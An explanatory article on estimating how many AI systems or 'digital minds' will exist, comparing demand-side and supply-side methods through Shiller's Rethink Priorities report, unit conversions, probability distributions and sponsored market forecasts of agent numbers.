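# Combining Demand-Side and Supply-Side Estimates of How Many AI Systems Will Exist

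## What is being estimated, and the two ways of estimating it

An AI system population is the number of AI systems of a stated kind that exist, or are running, at a stated time. The kind may be broad (every chatbot, software agent and robot controller) or narrow (AI tutors that remember one pupil), and the number depends heavily on that choice. Nobody counts all such systems today, and those of a future year such as 2050 can't be counted yet. Forecasters therefore start from either the uses people will have for AI systems or the computing capacity that will exist to run them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2025), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses both approaches for the same population and is the main published example of combining them.

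### Who needs the number

Engineers who plan networks, data centres and power need an estimate of how many AI systems will exist because each system adds load. In *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025) forecast 2 to 5 trillion AI agents by 2036, including chatbots, programs embedded in devices and small cloud services. They assume that each agent generates 2 gigabytes of traffic a day, compared with 0.1 gigabytes for each connected device. They forecast that total traffic will rise from 100 exabytes a day in 2026 to about 8,000 in 2036. Nearly all of the 2036 figure comes from the agent count, so if that count is ten times too high, the traffic forecast is also about ten times too high. Electricity raises the same problem. The AI chips covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would already draw over 10 gigawatts,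 about twice the average consumption of New York City.

Economists want a count because AI systems may come to act as workers. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research institute Epoch AI, argues that labour limits growth, and that no country can double its human population in a year but chip makers can double the number of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, on the tasks that AI could then do. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses the same question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. The essay likens adding a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to doubling the US workforce. A very small population would change the economy little, and human researchers might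 still do most of the work of improving AI.

The third group is concerned with the moral status of AI. If some AI systems can be harmed, the scale of the harm depends on how many there are. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median answer was that within five years of the first such system, their collective capacity for welfare could equal that of a billion humans. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously. One reason to expect fast growth is that software is easy to copy. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin make this point and quote Shulman and Bostrom, who wrote in 2022 that the number of digital minds could soon grow exponentially "until limited by other constraints". How tight those constraints are depends on the supply of computing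 power.

### The two routes

A demand-side estimate is a count built from uses, potential users, adoption rates and systems per user. Take an invented town with 100,000 adults. Suppose that 20% of them will want an AI language tutor and that each of these will keep 1.5 tutors on average, since some people study two languages:

100,000 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 30,000 tutors.

A fuller estimate repeats the sum for every other use and adds the results.

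A supply-side estimate is a count built from computing capacity, the share of it used and the computing each system needs. The usual measure of capacity is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second: roughly, how many sums a chip can do each second. Suppose that the same town has a data centre rated at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, that its operator gives 5% of this to tutors (the compute share), and that one running tutor needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s (the compute per system):

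10¹⁸ × 0.05 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 25,000 tutors.

The town probably isn't 5,000 tutors short, even though the two figures differ by that much. The first figure is the number of tutors that have a pupil, whether or not a lesson is going on, and the second is the number running at the same moment. Both figures need to be in the same unit before they can be compared.

Supply-side counts of this kind are older than Shiller's report. *Counting AGIs* describes one by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson took the computing that OpenAI had probably used to train its model GPT-4, divided it by a training time of 115 days, and got about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of hardware. He estimated that GPT-4 needed 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), so the hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies running at 10 tokens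 a second each. Every input is a guess, because OpenAI published none of them, but the calculation is short and readers can substitute their own values.

Forecasters also distinguish "top-down" estimates, which start from a total and cut it down or divide it up, from "bottom-up" estimates, which add up separate items. These terms describe how an estimate is calculated, not whether it measures supply or demand. Shiller's demand-side estimate is bottom-up because he estimates virtual friends, therapists, household robots, virtual employees and other categories separately, then adds them. His supply-side estimate is top-down because he starts with the capacity of all the world's AI chips and narrows it to the fraction that runs digital minds.

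Other estimates work the opposite way. Epoch AI estimates chip supply from the bottom up by adding separate figures for the chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, drawn where possible from company accounts. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the total in January 2026 exceeded the computing power of 15 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues estimate use from the top down. They start with 25 billion connected devices in 2026 and assume that this number grows by 5% a year. They also assume, without considering what the agents would be used for, that the number of agents per device rises from 2 to 100 over ten years. That gives about 41 billion devices and 4.1 trillion agents in 2036.

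The distinction matters because the two methods are prone to different errors. A bottom-up count can omit an item or count one twice. For example, Shiller's model treats an AI therapist and an AI secretary as separate, though he grants that a single AI might serve someone as both. A top-down count is unlikely to miss a whole category, but it depends mostly on one or two ratios, such as agents per device or the compute share, for which there may be very little evidence.

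### Medians, means and log spread

Both methods multiply uncertain factors, some of which could be ten or a hundred times too high or too low. An error bar of "plus or minus 30%" is too narrow to be useful, so forecasters work in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which puts 5 million and 500 million two orders of magnitude apart.

An estimate of this kind is best stated as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values the number might take. The true number is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability. The true number has a 95% chance of being below the 95th percentile, and a 90% interval usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

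The most convenient distribution here is the log-normal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed. It suits quantities that are uncertain by a multiplicative factor. A product of several independent uncertain factors should be roughly log-normal, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of several independent uncertain terms tends towards a normal distribution. The width of a log-normal estimate is its log spread, the standard deviation of its base-10 logarithm. With a log spread of 1, about 68% of the probability lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median.

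Epoch AI's digital workers make a good example. The median is 7 million and the 90% interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million.

- The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, and the base-10 logarithm of 750 is 2.88. The interval spans almost three orders of magnitude.
- The middle 90% of a normal distribution covers 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing 2.88 by 3.29 gives a log spread of about 0.87.
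- One standard deviation is therefore a factor of 10^0.87, or about 7.5. Roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 0.9 million and 52 million workers.
- The mean of a log-normal distribution is its median multiplied by e^((2.303 × log spread)² ÷ 2). Here the multiplier is about 7.6, which puts the mean near 53 million.

The mean of the same forecast is more than seven times its median. Small chances of very large numbers pull the mean up, and the true number has only about a 16% chance of exceeding it. Two people quoting "the estimate" from this distribution could therefore differ by almost an order of magnitude, so a figure in this field is nearly useless unless it is labelled as a median or a mean. The log-normal also only approximates Epoch AI's finding. On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's interval is centred on 11 million rather than 7 million, so its upper side is somewhat longer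 than in a log-normal.

Some of that width comes from the choice of method. Epoch AI compared the tokens GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, produces in a day with the tokens a human worker gets through while thinking or doing a task. It also mentions an older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that may be equivalent to a human brain. For the same hardware, this gives about 100,000 workers, nearly two orders of magnitude fewer than the token comparison.

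### Shiller's report

Shiller estimated how many "digital minds" there will be up to 2050. He uses the term for AI systems that show several, but not necessarily all, of these observable traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to navigate a real or digital environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence or mental flexibility. The definition implies nothing about consciousness. Shiller chose it partly because it is easier to predict whether a future system will look like a candidate for moral concern than whether it will be one, and partly because appearances will shape public reaction.

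His first approach is the demand side. It works through the uses one at a time, and for each it runs a model of how many consumers might adopt the product and how quickly. The second approach is the supply side, which combines scenarios for the growth of global computing with assumptions about the share that digital minds will get and the computing that each will need. Shiller reads the two together, as information about demand and about possible supply. His headline results are these:

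| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, "moderate" | Supply, "optimistic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.82 million | 2.26 billion | 44.0 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20.1 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.66 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 62.6 billion | 2.24 billion | 249 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 91.3 billion | 2.32 billion | 284 billion |

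The demand-side columns are points in a probability distribution, while each supply-side column is a scenario that follows from one fixed set of assumptions. Shiller attaches no probability to these scenarios. In the "Moderate" scenario, 0.01% of the world's AI computing capacity goes to digital minds. In the "Optimistic" scenario, the share is 0.1% and capacity grows faster. Both scenarios assume that one mind needs as much computing capacity as Llama-2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023.

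Moderate supply exceeds median demand in every year, by a factor of about 9 in 2030 and 1.7 in 2050. The gap within the demand estimates is far larger, with the 97.5th percentile 68 times the median in 2050. The mix of systems also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. At the median, Shiller expects consumer products with a personality (virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters) to dominate. The largest contributions to the mean come from inhabitants of simulations and replacements for white-collar workers, because there could be extremely many of them, though he thinks large numbers are unlikely.

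The report states its result inconsistently. The abstract gives "hundreds of millions" of digital minds by 2050, while the executive summary gives hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050. The table's median demand-side estimate for 2050 is 1.34 billion, so the abstract's figure is on the low side and the table is better to cite.

Shiller concludes that the two approaches converge on a number of digital minds somewhere from millions to tens of billions, growing steadily, though he warns against taking this as a confident prediction. He also thinks computing is unlikely to be a hard limit, because he expects enough capacity to meet demand for the most obvious uses. The number would then depend more on whether people want digital minds and feel comfortable with them. He adds that strong demand would draw in a larger share of computing and more spending on chips,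 though scarcity might still limit some of the more indulgent uses.

### The order of the work

Testing those two conclusions and arriving at a single estimate takes several steps, each of which relies on the one before. Shiller's figures for 2050 are the running example. The arithmetic on them illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

1. Choose a unit, and convert both estimates to it.
2. Build the demand-side estimate as a probability distribution.
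3. Do the same for the supply side, which means giving probabilities to what Shiller left as scenarios.
4. Decide whether supply caps demand.
5. Work out how much any agreement between the two estimates proves, and where they disagree, find the cause.
6. Pool the two distributions into one, if they really are estimates of the same quantity.
7. Report the result in a form that does not hide an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

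## Choosing a unit and converting both estimates to it

Published counts of AI systems differ by several orders of magnitude, largely because forecasters disagree about what counts as one system. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues estimate that there will be 50 to 100 billion AI agents in 2026 and 2 to 5 trillion by 2036. Epoch AI's estimate for a company like OpenAI was about 7 million digital workers in 2025. The 2026 agent count is 7,000 to 14,000 times the worker count, though the dates are only a year apart. Part of the gap exists because the agent count covers the world and the worker count covers a single company. But even if OpenAI had only a tenth of the world's AI computing, the worldwide figure would be about 70 million workers, and agents would still outnumber them by at least 700 to 1.

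The rest of the gap comes mostly from the definitions. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues count microservices, small programs that each do one job inside a larger application, as agents. They expect the number of agents per device to rise partly because engineers are splitting software into more microservices. Splitting one assistant into twenty microservices adds nineteen agents to such a count, though the user still has one assistant. A digital worker, by contrast, is all the AI output that would replace one person's work, however many programs produce it.

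The assumed growth curve affects the estimate far less than the definition of an agent does. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues get 4.1 trillion agents from an exponential model. They also use a logistic model, in which growth slows as the total approaches an assumed ceiling of 5 trillion. Starting from 50 billion agents, that model gives about 1.8 trillion. Changing the curve therefore changes the result by a factor of 2.3, while changing the definition can change it by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The broad definition may suit network planners, because the microservices it counts also generate traffic, but it would badly mislead anyone interested in jobs or welfare.

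### Five units

The invented town from the previous section shows how much the count can depend on the unit. It has 30,000 AI language tutors, each with a pupil. Suppose they all use the same model, each gives 3 hours of lessons a week, and a human tutor would teach 30 hours a week.

| Unit | What counts as one | Count in the town | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained set of weights, however many copies are running | 1 | How many designs would a regulator have to test? |
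| Running instance | A conversation or task in progress at a given moment | About 540 on average | How many chips and how much power do the systems need? |
| Worker-equivalent | AI output equal to that of one full-time human | 3,000 | What happens to jobs and wages? |
| Persistent role | A system that holds a role for a user or organisation | 30,000 | How many people have an AI tutor, friend or assistant? |
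| Subjective hour | An hour of activity at human pace | 90,000 a week | How much thinking, or possibly experience, takes place? |

Existing systems are persistent roles, and concurrent systems are running instances. The town's 90,000 lesson-hours, spread over the 168 hours in a week, require an average of about 540 tutors running at once, far fewer than the 25,000 its data centre can run.

Shiller chose a unit close to the persistent role. He counted individuals that occupy a specific social or economic relationship and that people understand to have a fairly coherent point of view. He also considered counting the basic computations that AI systems perform, which would avoid having to decide where one individual ends and another begins. However, readers would need some sense of what a given number of computations means, and the result would depend heavily on how much of the available hardware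 was in use. Another option was to measure welfare directly, but that would require predicting the inner workings of systems that nobody has built.

### Why one model can serve many personas

Many persistent roles can share one model and the same hardware. A language model's weights are a set of numbers that stay fixed during a conversation. To make the model act as one user's virtual friend, the operator's software gives it a text describing the friend's character, what the friend remembers about the user, and the conversation so far. The model writes the reply one token at a time. Given a different text, the same weights produce a different friend. Shiller gives the example of one model on one cluster of GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, providing conversations for a hundred virtual friends.

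The hardware doesn't divide neatly into individuals either. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe two practices that prevent a one-to-one match between conversations and machines. In multi-tenancy, a single GPU processes several conversations in parallel. In distributed processing, successive steps of one conversation go to different machines, perhaps in New York, then Texas, then California.

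In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025), Shiller asked how many minds a cluster could contain if interwoven computations like these would produce consciousness when run in isolation. He found two coherent positions, that one cluster could contain many minds or that it could contain at most one, and no clear way to choose between them. The count of conscious minds in the cluster with a hundred virtual friends could therefore be a hundred times higher on one position than on the other, even if everyone agreed on the technical facts.

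Beckmann and Butlin set out several other candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has discussed for what a user is talking to: the model, the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model), the virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware) and the thread (a series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another). Chalmers rejects the model partly because it doesn't change over a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues instead for virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world but is still one cart to the shopper.

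Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because a model producing a token draws on stored intermediate results from every earlier token, as well as on the words themselves. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to these stored results (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. They think these links give a conversation something like psychological continuity, and that changing the model breaks it. If a service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through a conversation, they would count two individuals where Chalmers counts one.

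Other views change the count much more. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously a "model-persona" view. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains that this view groups together the stretches of different conversations in which one model adopts the same persona, so a million people using the same default assistant could all be talking to one individual. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the only plausible candidates for consciousness are physical implementations of a model and single forward passes, or runs through the weights. A model makes at least one pass for every token it writes, so a 500-token reply would involve about 500 candidates. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes Birch on another possibility, in which ten underlying subjects generate one user's AI friend and also millions of other users' characters.

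Forecasters don't have to settle this dispute if they state their unit. Shiller aims to count interfaces as users see them, so the hundred virtual friends in his example count as a hundred. This number can be forecast because it depends on how many people adopt a product, not on a theory of mind. But it can't be read as a count of conscious beings, and someone who accepted the one-mind-per-cluster view would need a completely different calculation.

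### Weighting by traits and by hours

In a count of roles, a virtual pet that someone plays with for 5 hours a year counts as much as a virtual researcher that never stops working. Shiller therefore also reports results with two weights applied.

The first weight reflects how strongly a system shows the five traits in Shiller's definition of a digital mind. He rates each trait as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), adds the ratings, squares the sum and divides by 225, the square of the maximum sum of 15. A virtual friend rates high on every trait except the ability to navigate an environment, where it rates moderate, so its sum is 14 and its weight is 196 ÷ 225 = 0.87. A virtual researcher has a sum of 9 and a weight of 81 ÷ 225 = 0.36. Shiller squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another, as when greater intelligence allows a system to be more of an agent.

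The lowest possible rating is 1, so a system with the lowest rating on everything still has a sum of 5 and a weight of 0.11. Nine such systems would count as much as one with the top rating on everything. The weight is therefore useful for comparing systems that already qualify as digital minds, but it can't be used to decide which systems qualify.

The second weight is the number of hours a system is active per year. Multiplying the number of systems by both weights gives Shiller's measure of relative importance. The table uses his ratings and operating times. The active share is the average fraction of time that an existing system is running.

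| Kind of system | Time active | Active share | Trait weight | Weighted hours a year, per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual pet | 5 to 100 hours a year | 0.0006 to 0.011 | 0.54 | 3 to 54 |
| Virtual friend | 6 hours a week | 0.036 | 0.87 | 272 |
| Robot pet | 3 hours a day | 0.125 | 0.87 | 954 |
| Robot nanny | 12 hours a day | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1,947 |
| Virtual employee | 24 subjective hours a day | 1 | 0.36 | 3,154 |
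| Simulated inhabitant of a virtual world | Continuous | 1 | 0.87 | 7,631 |
| Virtual researcher | 10 subjective years a year | 1 | 0.36 | 31,536 |

One virtual researcher counts for as much as 116 virtual friends, almost entirely because it has far more subjective hours. Shiller assumes that researchers work continuously and think ten times as fast as a human, which gives them 281 times the subjective hours of a friend. Without the squaring in the trait formula, the ratio would be 181, so the exact formula matters much less than the hours. Those hours are guesses, and Shiller notes that if computing were cheap enough, a virtual friend might run for much longer than 6 hours a week or think at length about every remark.

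With both weights applied, virtual friends and robot pets dominate Shiller's median projection, while researchers and employees dominate the mean. These weighted results suit questions about welfare or total activity. But they are no longer counts of systems, and a low trait weight doesn't reduce the computing a system needs, so they shouldn't be compared with the number of systems the world's chips could run.

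### From existing systems to concurrent systems

Comparing demand with supply requires only the active share:

concurrent systems = existing systems × active share.

A virtual friend that runs for 6 of the 168 hours in a week has an active share of 6 ÷ 168 = 0.036. If all 1.34 billion systems in Shiller's median demand-side estimate for 2050 were used like virtual friends, the number running at an average moment would be

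1.34 billion × 0.036 = about 48 million.

Shiller's supply-side figures are numbers of concurrent systems. He writes that they reflect how many minds could be active at a given moment, and that most AI systems might need to be active only occasionally. His summary table puts them beside demand-side figures for existing systems without converting either. Without conversion, his moderate supply estimate for 2050, 2.32 billion, is 1.7 times median demand. After conversion it is about 48 times median demand, so the figures in the table are close partly because they are in different units.

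The same formula works in reverse. Dividing 2.32 billion by the active share shows that this capacity could run about 65 billion virtual friends, each active for 6 hours a week. Either unit works as long as both estimates use it.

The factor of 48 depends on treating the whole population as virtual friends, and Shiller's 1.34 billion is a mixture. The right active share for a mixture is the average over all the systems in it, and a few that run all the time can dominate that average. Suppose that 90% of the systems are used like virtual friends and 10% run continuously:

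0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.132.

The number of systems running at an average moment rises to about 177 million, and the ratio of supply to demand falls to 13. The tenth of systems that are always on make up three quarters of those running. A forecaster who has to guess active shares should therefore put most of their effort into the kinds of system that might always be on.

"Running" also needs a definition. Shiller assumes that a robot pet is paused for the 21 hours a day when nobody is engaging with it. He mentions that it could instead stay aware during those hours. If that took as much computing as play does, the active share would be 1 instead of 0.125, and the same number of pets would need eight times the computing.

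### Daily peaks and fast systems

Average use understates demand at peak hours. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone talks to a virtual friend only between 6 and 10 in the evening, and that everyone's evening falls at the same time. Each person's 6 hours a week would then fall within a 28-hour window, so the share of systems running during that window would be 6 ÷ 28 = 0.21. Of 1.34 billion existing systems, 287 million would be running at once, six times the average. Supply would be about 8 times peak demand, rather than 48 times average demand.

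The real peak would be lower because evenings arrive at different times around the world. An operator could use a data centre in Asia for European users while most people in Asia are asleep, if the delay was acceptable and the law allowed it. Some work can also wait. A virtual employee can prepare a report overnight, but most people want an AI friend to reply while they are awake. Capacity therefore has to cover the peak in urgent uses, and work that can wait can run in the quieter hours.

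Fast systems push the conversion the other way. Shiller's supply-side figures assume a standard mind that processes 100 tokens a second. On the same basis, a virtual researcher that lives through 10 subjective years in one calendar year needs as much computing as 10 standard minds. The formula then needs a speed factor:

standard minds running = existing systems × active share × speed.

For a virtual friend the three terms give 0.036 standard minds per existing system, and for a virtual researcher they give 10. Suppose 90% of the 1.34 billion systems are virtual friends and 10% are virtual researchers. The friends need capacity for about 43 million standard minds and the researchers for 1.34 billion. The total is 1.38 billion, so supply is 1.7 times demand, the same ratio as before conversion. The ratios match only by coincidence, because of the mixture chosen, but the example shows that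 a minority of fast systems can cancel the whole effect of the virtual friends' idle time.

That mixture is unlikely to describe Shiller's median, which includes few researchers. He thinks there is a good chance that specialised tools that don't qualify as digital minds will do AI research. Researchers matter much more in his mean, so the mean and median probably need quite different conversion factors.

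### A checklist for matching the two estimates

Before comparing a demand-side estimate with a supply-side estimate, a forecaster should check four things.

1. Unit. Write down what counts as one system in each estimate. If one gives existing systems and the other concurrent systems, convert with the active share, and add a speed factor for any kind that runs faster than the standard system. State whether the result is an average or a peak.
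2. Date. Use the same year for both, and don't mix sales during a year with the number in existence at one time. Shiller's figures for virtual pets are licences sold in a year. He treats these as the population because owners soon lose interest, but for a product that people keep for five years, one year's sales would be far too low.
3. Geography. Shiller's supply covers AI chips worldwide, so it needs to be set against worldwide demand. A national comparison is harder because a country's users may depend on data centres abroad, and its own data centres may serve foreigners.
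4. Inclusion rule. Both estimates should cover the same kinds of system. Shiller's demand side leaves out digital minds that nobody really uses, such as the nine AI therapists that a consumer tries before settling on a tenth, or drones that an army buys and never turns on. Anyone who adds them should lower the average active share to match. His demand side does include robots, which may run on their own chips, while his supply side is based on chips of the kind built for data centres. He expects robots to be a fairly small part of the total, so this mismatch probably matters little for his figures, but it would matter a great deal in a forecast of household robots.

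## Building the demand-side estimate as a probability distribution

Shiller treats a digital mind as a product. A company launches it, a small part of the target market adopts it in the first year, and adoption then grows until it reaches a ceiling. He applies this "consumer model" to 16 uses, from virtual friends to military drones. Each use has different inputs, most of which are probability distributions. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from every distribution, calculates the number of systems in each year up to 2050, and repeats this many times. The results form a probability distribution for each year.

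### One draw by hand

Shiller describes the model in words. As a formula, it comes to

systems = P × (1 + g)^n × min[A × (1 + r)^n, M] × k × q

where n is the number of years since launch. Before launch, the number of systems is zero. The "min" takes the smaller of the two quantities in brackets, so adoption grows at the rate r until it reaches the ceiling M. The table explains the other symbols and gives Shiller's inputs for robot pets, with one value for each that a computer might draw. He sets the target population as a percentage of the world's pet owners. The example assumes 2 billion pet owners, a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple.

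| Input | Shiller's distribution | This draw |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | 50% chance of a launch around 2028 to 2032, 50% chance of none | 2030 |
| P, target population at launch | 5% to 25% of pet owners | 15%, or 300 million people |
| g, yearly growth of that population | Around 4% | 4% |
| A, share adopting in the first year | 0.25% to 2% | 0.7% |
| r, yearly growth of adoption | −10% to 150% | 70% |
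| M, highest share that will ever adopt | 10% to 30% | 20% |
| k, robot pets per owner | 1 (80% chance) or 2 (20% chance) | 1.2, the average |
| q, fraction that qualifies as digital minds | 1 | 1 |

In the launch year, 300 million × 0.007 × 1.2 = 2.5 million robot pets. By 2035 the target population has grown to 365 million and adoption to 9.9%, which gives about 44 million. In 2037 adoption would pass 28% without a ceiling, so the 20% limit takes over. After that, the number of robot pets rises only as fast as the target population. In 2050 it is

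657 million × 0.20 × 1.2 = 158 million.

In half of all runs there is no product, so the estimate is zero. In the other half, if adoption reaches its ceiling, the 2050 estimate is between 26 million (the low end of the ranges for both target and ceiling) and 394 million (the high end of both). The distribution therefore has a spike at zero and a separate hump in the tens or hundreds of millions. The median falls in or near the gap between them, so it summarizes the possible outcomes poorly.

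First-year adoption and its growth rate have little effect on the 2050 figure. In this example, adoption reaches its ceiling by then if it grows faster than about 18% a year. If Shiller's range of −10% to 150% is a 95% interval, about nine in ten sampled growth rates are above 18%. The same inputs matter a great deal for 2035, when growth of 10% a year gives 5 million robot pets and 150% gives 88 million. A forecaster interested in 2050 should therefore spend most of their time on whether the product will exist, how large the market is and what share of it will ever adopt the product.

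Two of the inputs look high. The target population grows by 4% a year, which Shiller describes as slightly above global population growth, but the world's population is growing by only about 1% a year. At 1%, the draw would give 88 million robot pets in 2050 instead of 158 million. A higher rate might be right if pet ownership spreads as incomes rise, but that needs its own argument. Adoption also grows quickly, at 70% a year. Shiller notes that smartphones took ten years after the iPhone's introduction to saturate their market, whereas robot pets in this draw take seven. Going from 0.7% to 20% in ten years would need growth of about 40% a year.

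The model suits products that people buy for themselves, because the number of people limits the number of systems. It is less helpful for other uses. Shiller bases his estimate of virtual employees on the number of companies with white-collar workers, so nearly all the uncertainty is in k, the number of systems per company. The numbers of virtual researchers and inhabitants of simulations have no obvious limit of this kind. Shiller also considers "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own goals without a set role. Some of these might copy themselves, and he acknowledges that the consumer model can't capture this.

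### Adding up the uses

To get a total for each year, Shiller separately adds the medians, means and 97.5th percentiles of the 16 uses. For 2050, this gives 1.34 billion, 12.1 billion and 91.3 billion, respectively. Means can always be added this way, even if the uses affect one another, but medians and percentiles usually can't.

Virtual employees illustrate the problem. The median estimate of their number in 2050 is zero, because Shiller thinks companies may well automate office work with tools that don't qualify as digital minds. The mean is 1.26 billion and the 97.5th percentile is 9.94 billion. When Shiller adds the medians, virtual employees contribute nothing to the total, though they account for about a tenth of the combined mean.

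A simpler case shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are ten uses, and each has a 30% chance of producing a billion systems and a 70% chance of producing none. Each use has a median of zero, so the medians add up to zero. But if the uses are independent, the chance that none of them produces any systems is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and the median of the total is 3 billion.

Adding percentiles has the opposite effect at the upper end, where it overstates the total. Each use has a 97.5th percentile of 1 billion, so the ten percentiles add up to 10 billion. If the uses are independent, the total reaches 10 billion only when all ten succeed, which has a probability of 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000. The true 97.5th percentile of the total is 6 billion.

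| How the ten uses are related | Chance of no systems at all | Median total | Mean total | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Partly dependent on social acceptance | 17% | 3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| All succeed or fail together | 70% | 0 | 3 billion | 10 billion |

The middle row assumes a 50% chance that society accepts person-like AI. If it does, each use has a 50% chance of success; if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each use still has a 30% chance overall, so the mean stays at 3 billion. But the shared cause makes both extremes more likely than if the uses were independent.

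The bottom row equals the sums of the individual uses' medians and percentiles. Those sums are correct when all the uses rise and fall together, so that a world at the 97.5th percentile for virtual friends is also at the 97.5th percentile for drones and every other use. Shiller acknowledges that his upper figure assumes every product is at its limit, and that the uses may be correlated. If they are partly independent, his 91.3 billion is probably too high for a 97.5th percentile and his 1.34 billion is probably too low for a median.

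Forecasters can avoid the problem by adding the categories together within each run of the simulation. The computer draws the numbers of virtual friends, robot pets, employees and so on for one possible future, adds them and records the total. After many runs, forecasters can report the median and percentiles of the recorded totals.

### Shared causes and substitutes

Adding within each run gives the right answer only if the runs reflect how the uses are related. Some causes, such as the public's comfort with person-like AI, raise or lower demand for many uses at once. A strong stigma, or a law against overly social AI, would reduce the numbers of virtual friends, tutors and nannies together. Companies might also make office software blander in response, so fewer workplace systems would qualify as digital minds. Acceptance could spread too, since people who got used to one kind of AI companion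 might become more open to others.

To include such a cause, the computer first draws the level of social acceptance in each run, then draws every use's adoption ceiling and qualifying fraction from distributions that depend on that level. The forecaster has to guess how strongly each use depends on acceptance, but assuming the uses are independent is a less plausible guess.

Other events raise demand for one use of AI and lower it for another. Shiller points out that if AI takes over office jobs, human carers may become cheaper or easier to find, which would reduce demand for robot nannies. Automation could also leave many people with less money for AI companions, or with more if they shared in the profits. A simulation that ignored these links would produce too many runs in which demand was high for both virtual employees and robot nannies.

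Substitution can also lower the total itself. Suppose that a billion people each want an AI friend, an AI secretary and an AI tutor, making 3 billion roles. If half of them let a single system fill all three roles, the number of systems is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) × 1 billion = 2 billion.

Shiller calls his model's lack of such overlap a significant limitation, but he doubts that it changes the results radically, because the uses differ so much in scale. Merging a small category into a large one barely affects the total. This argument supports his mean better than his median, because the friends, secretaries and game characters that dominate the median could all come from one app. Even so, completely merging three equal categories would cut the total by a factor of three, which is small compared with the factor of 68 between his median and his 97.5th percentile.

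Leaving out uses, by contrast, can make the estimate too low. For example, Shiller excludes self-driving cars and smart appliances with personalities because he sees little value in giving them minds. If he is wrong, they could add a very large number of systems, since a household might own a dozen appliances.

### Market forecasts of agent numbers

Market researchers and software companies have published much larger numbers for much earlier dates. The best known is the market research company IDC's forecast in *1.3 Billion AI Agents by 2028*, a short paper published in May 2025. Microsoft sponsored the paper, according to a footnote in a presentation by Microsoft (2025). ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* covered the company's use of the figure at its Build 2025 conference, where it launched tools for customising and coordinating agents. The forecast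 may still be right, but Microsoft paid for a prediction of strong demand for something it sells, which is a reason to look for a forecast without a sponsor.

IDC's own later forecast, *Agent Adoption* (2025), is lower. Published in December, it projects just over 1 billion actively deployed agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million agents in 2025 and average growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate there would be about 400 million agents in 2028, less than a third of the number in the paper Microsoft sponsored seven months earlier. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since "actively deployed" could exclude agents that companies have built but don't use. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026), by an IDC vice president, still gave the figure of 1 billion by 2029 in April 2026. IDC has a commercial interest too, because it sells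 research to the technology companies it urges to prepare for this growth.

A company's target is even weaker evidence. In September 2024, the business software company Salesforce announced Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. In the press release, chief executive Marc Benioff said Salesforce aimed "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025" (Salesforce, 2024). A week later, he told Bloomberg that he wanted a billion agents with customers within 12 months, an earlier deadline (Fortune, 2024). Salesforce had a direct financial interest in Agentforce's adoption because customers pay to use it.

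The target now looks far too optimistic. IDC's figures imply that the world had about 25 million agents in 2025, a fortieth of what Salesforce alone had hoped to reach. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in October that Salesforce's own customers were surprised by how slowly companies were deploying agents. Benioff told Marketing-Interactive that innovation was "outstripping customer adoption".

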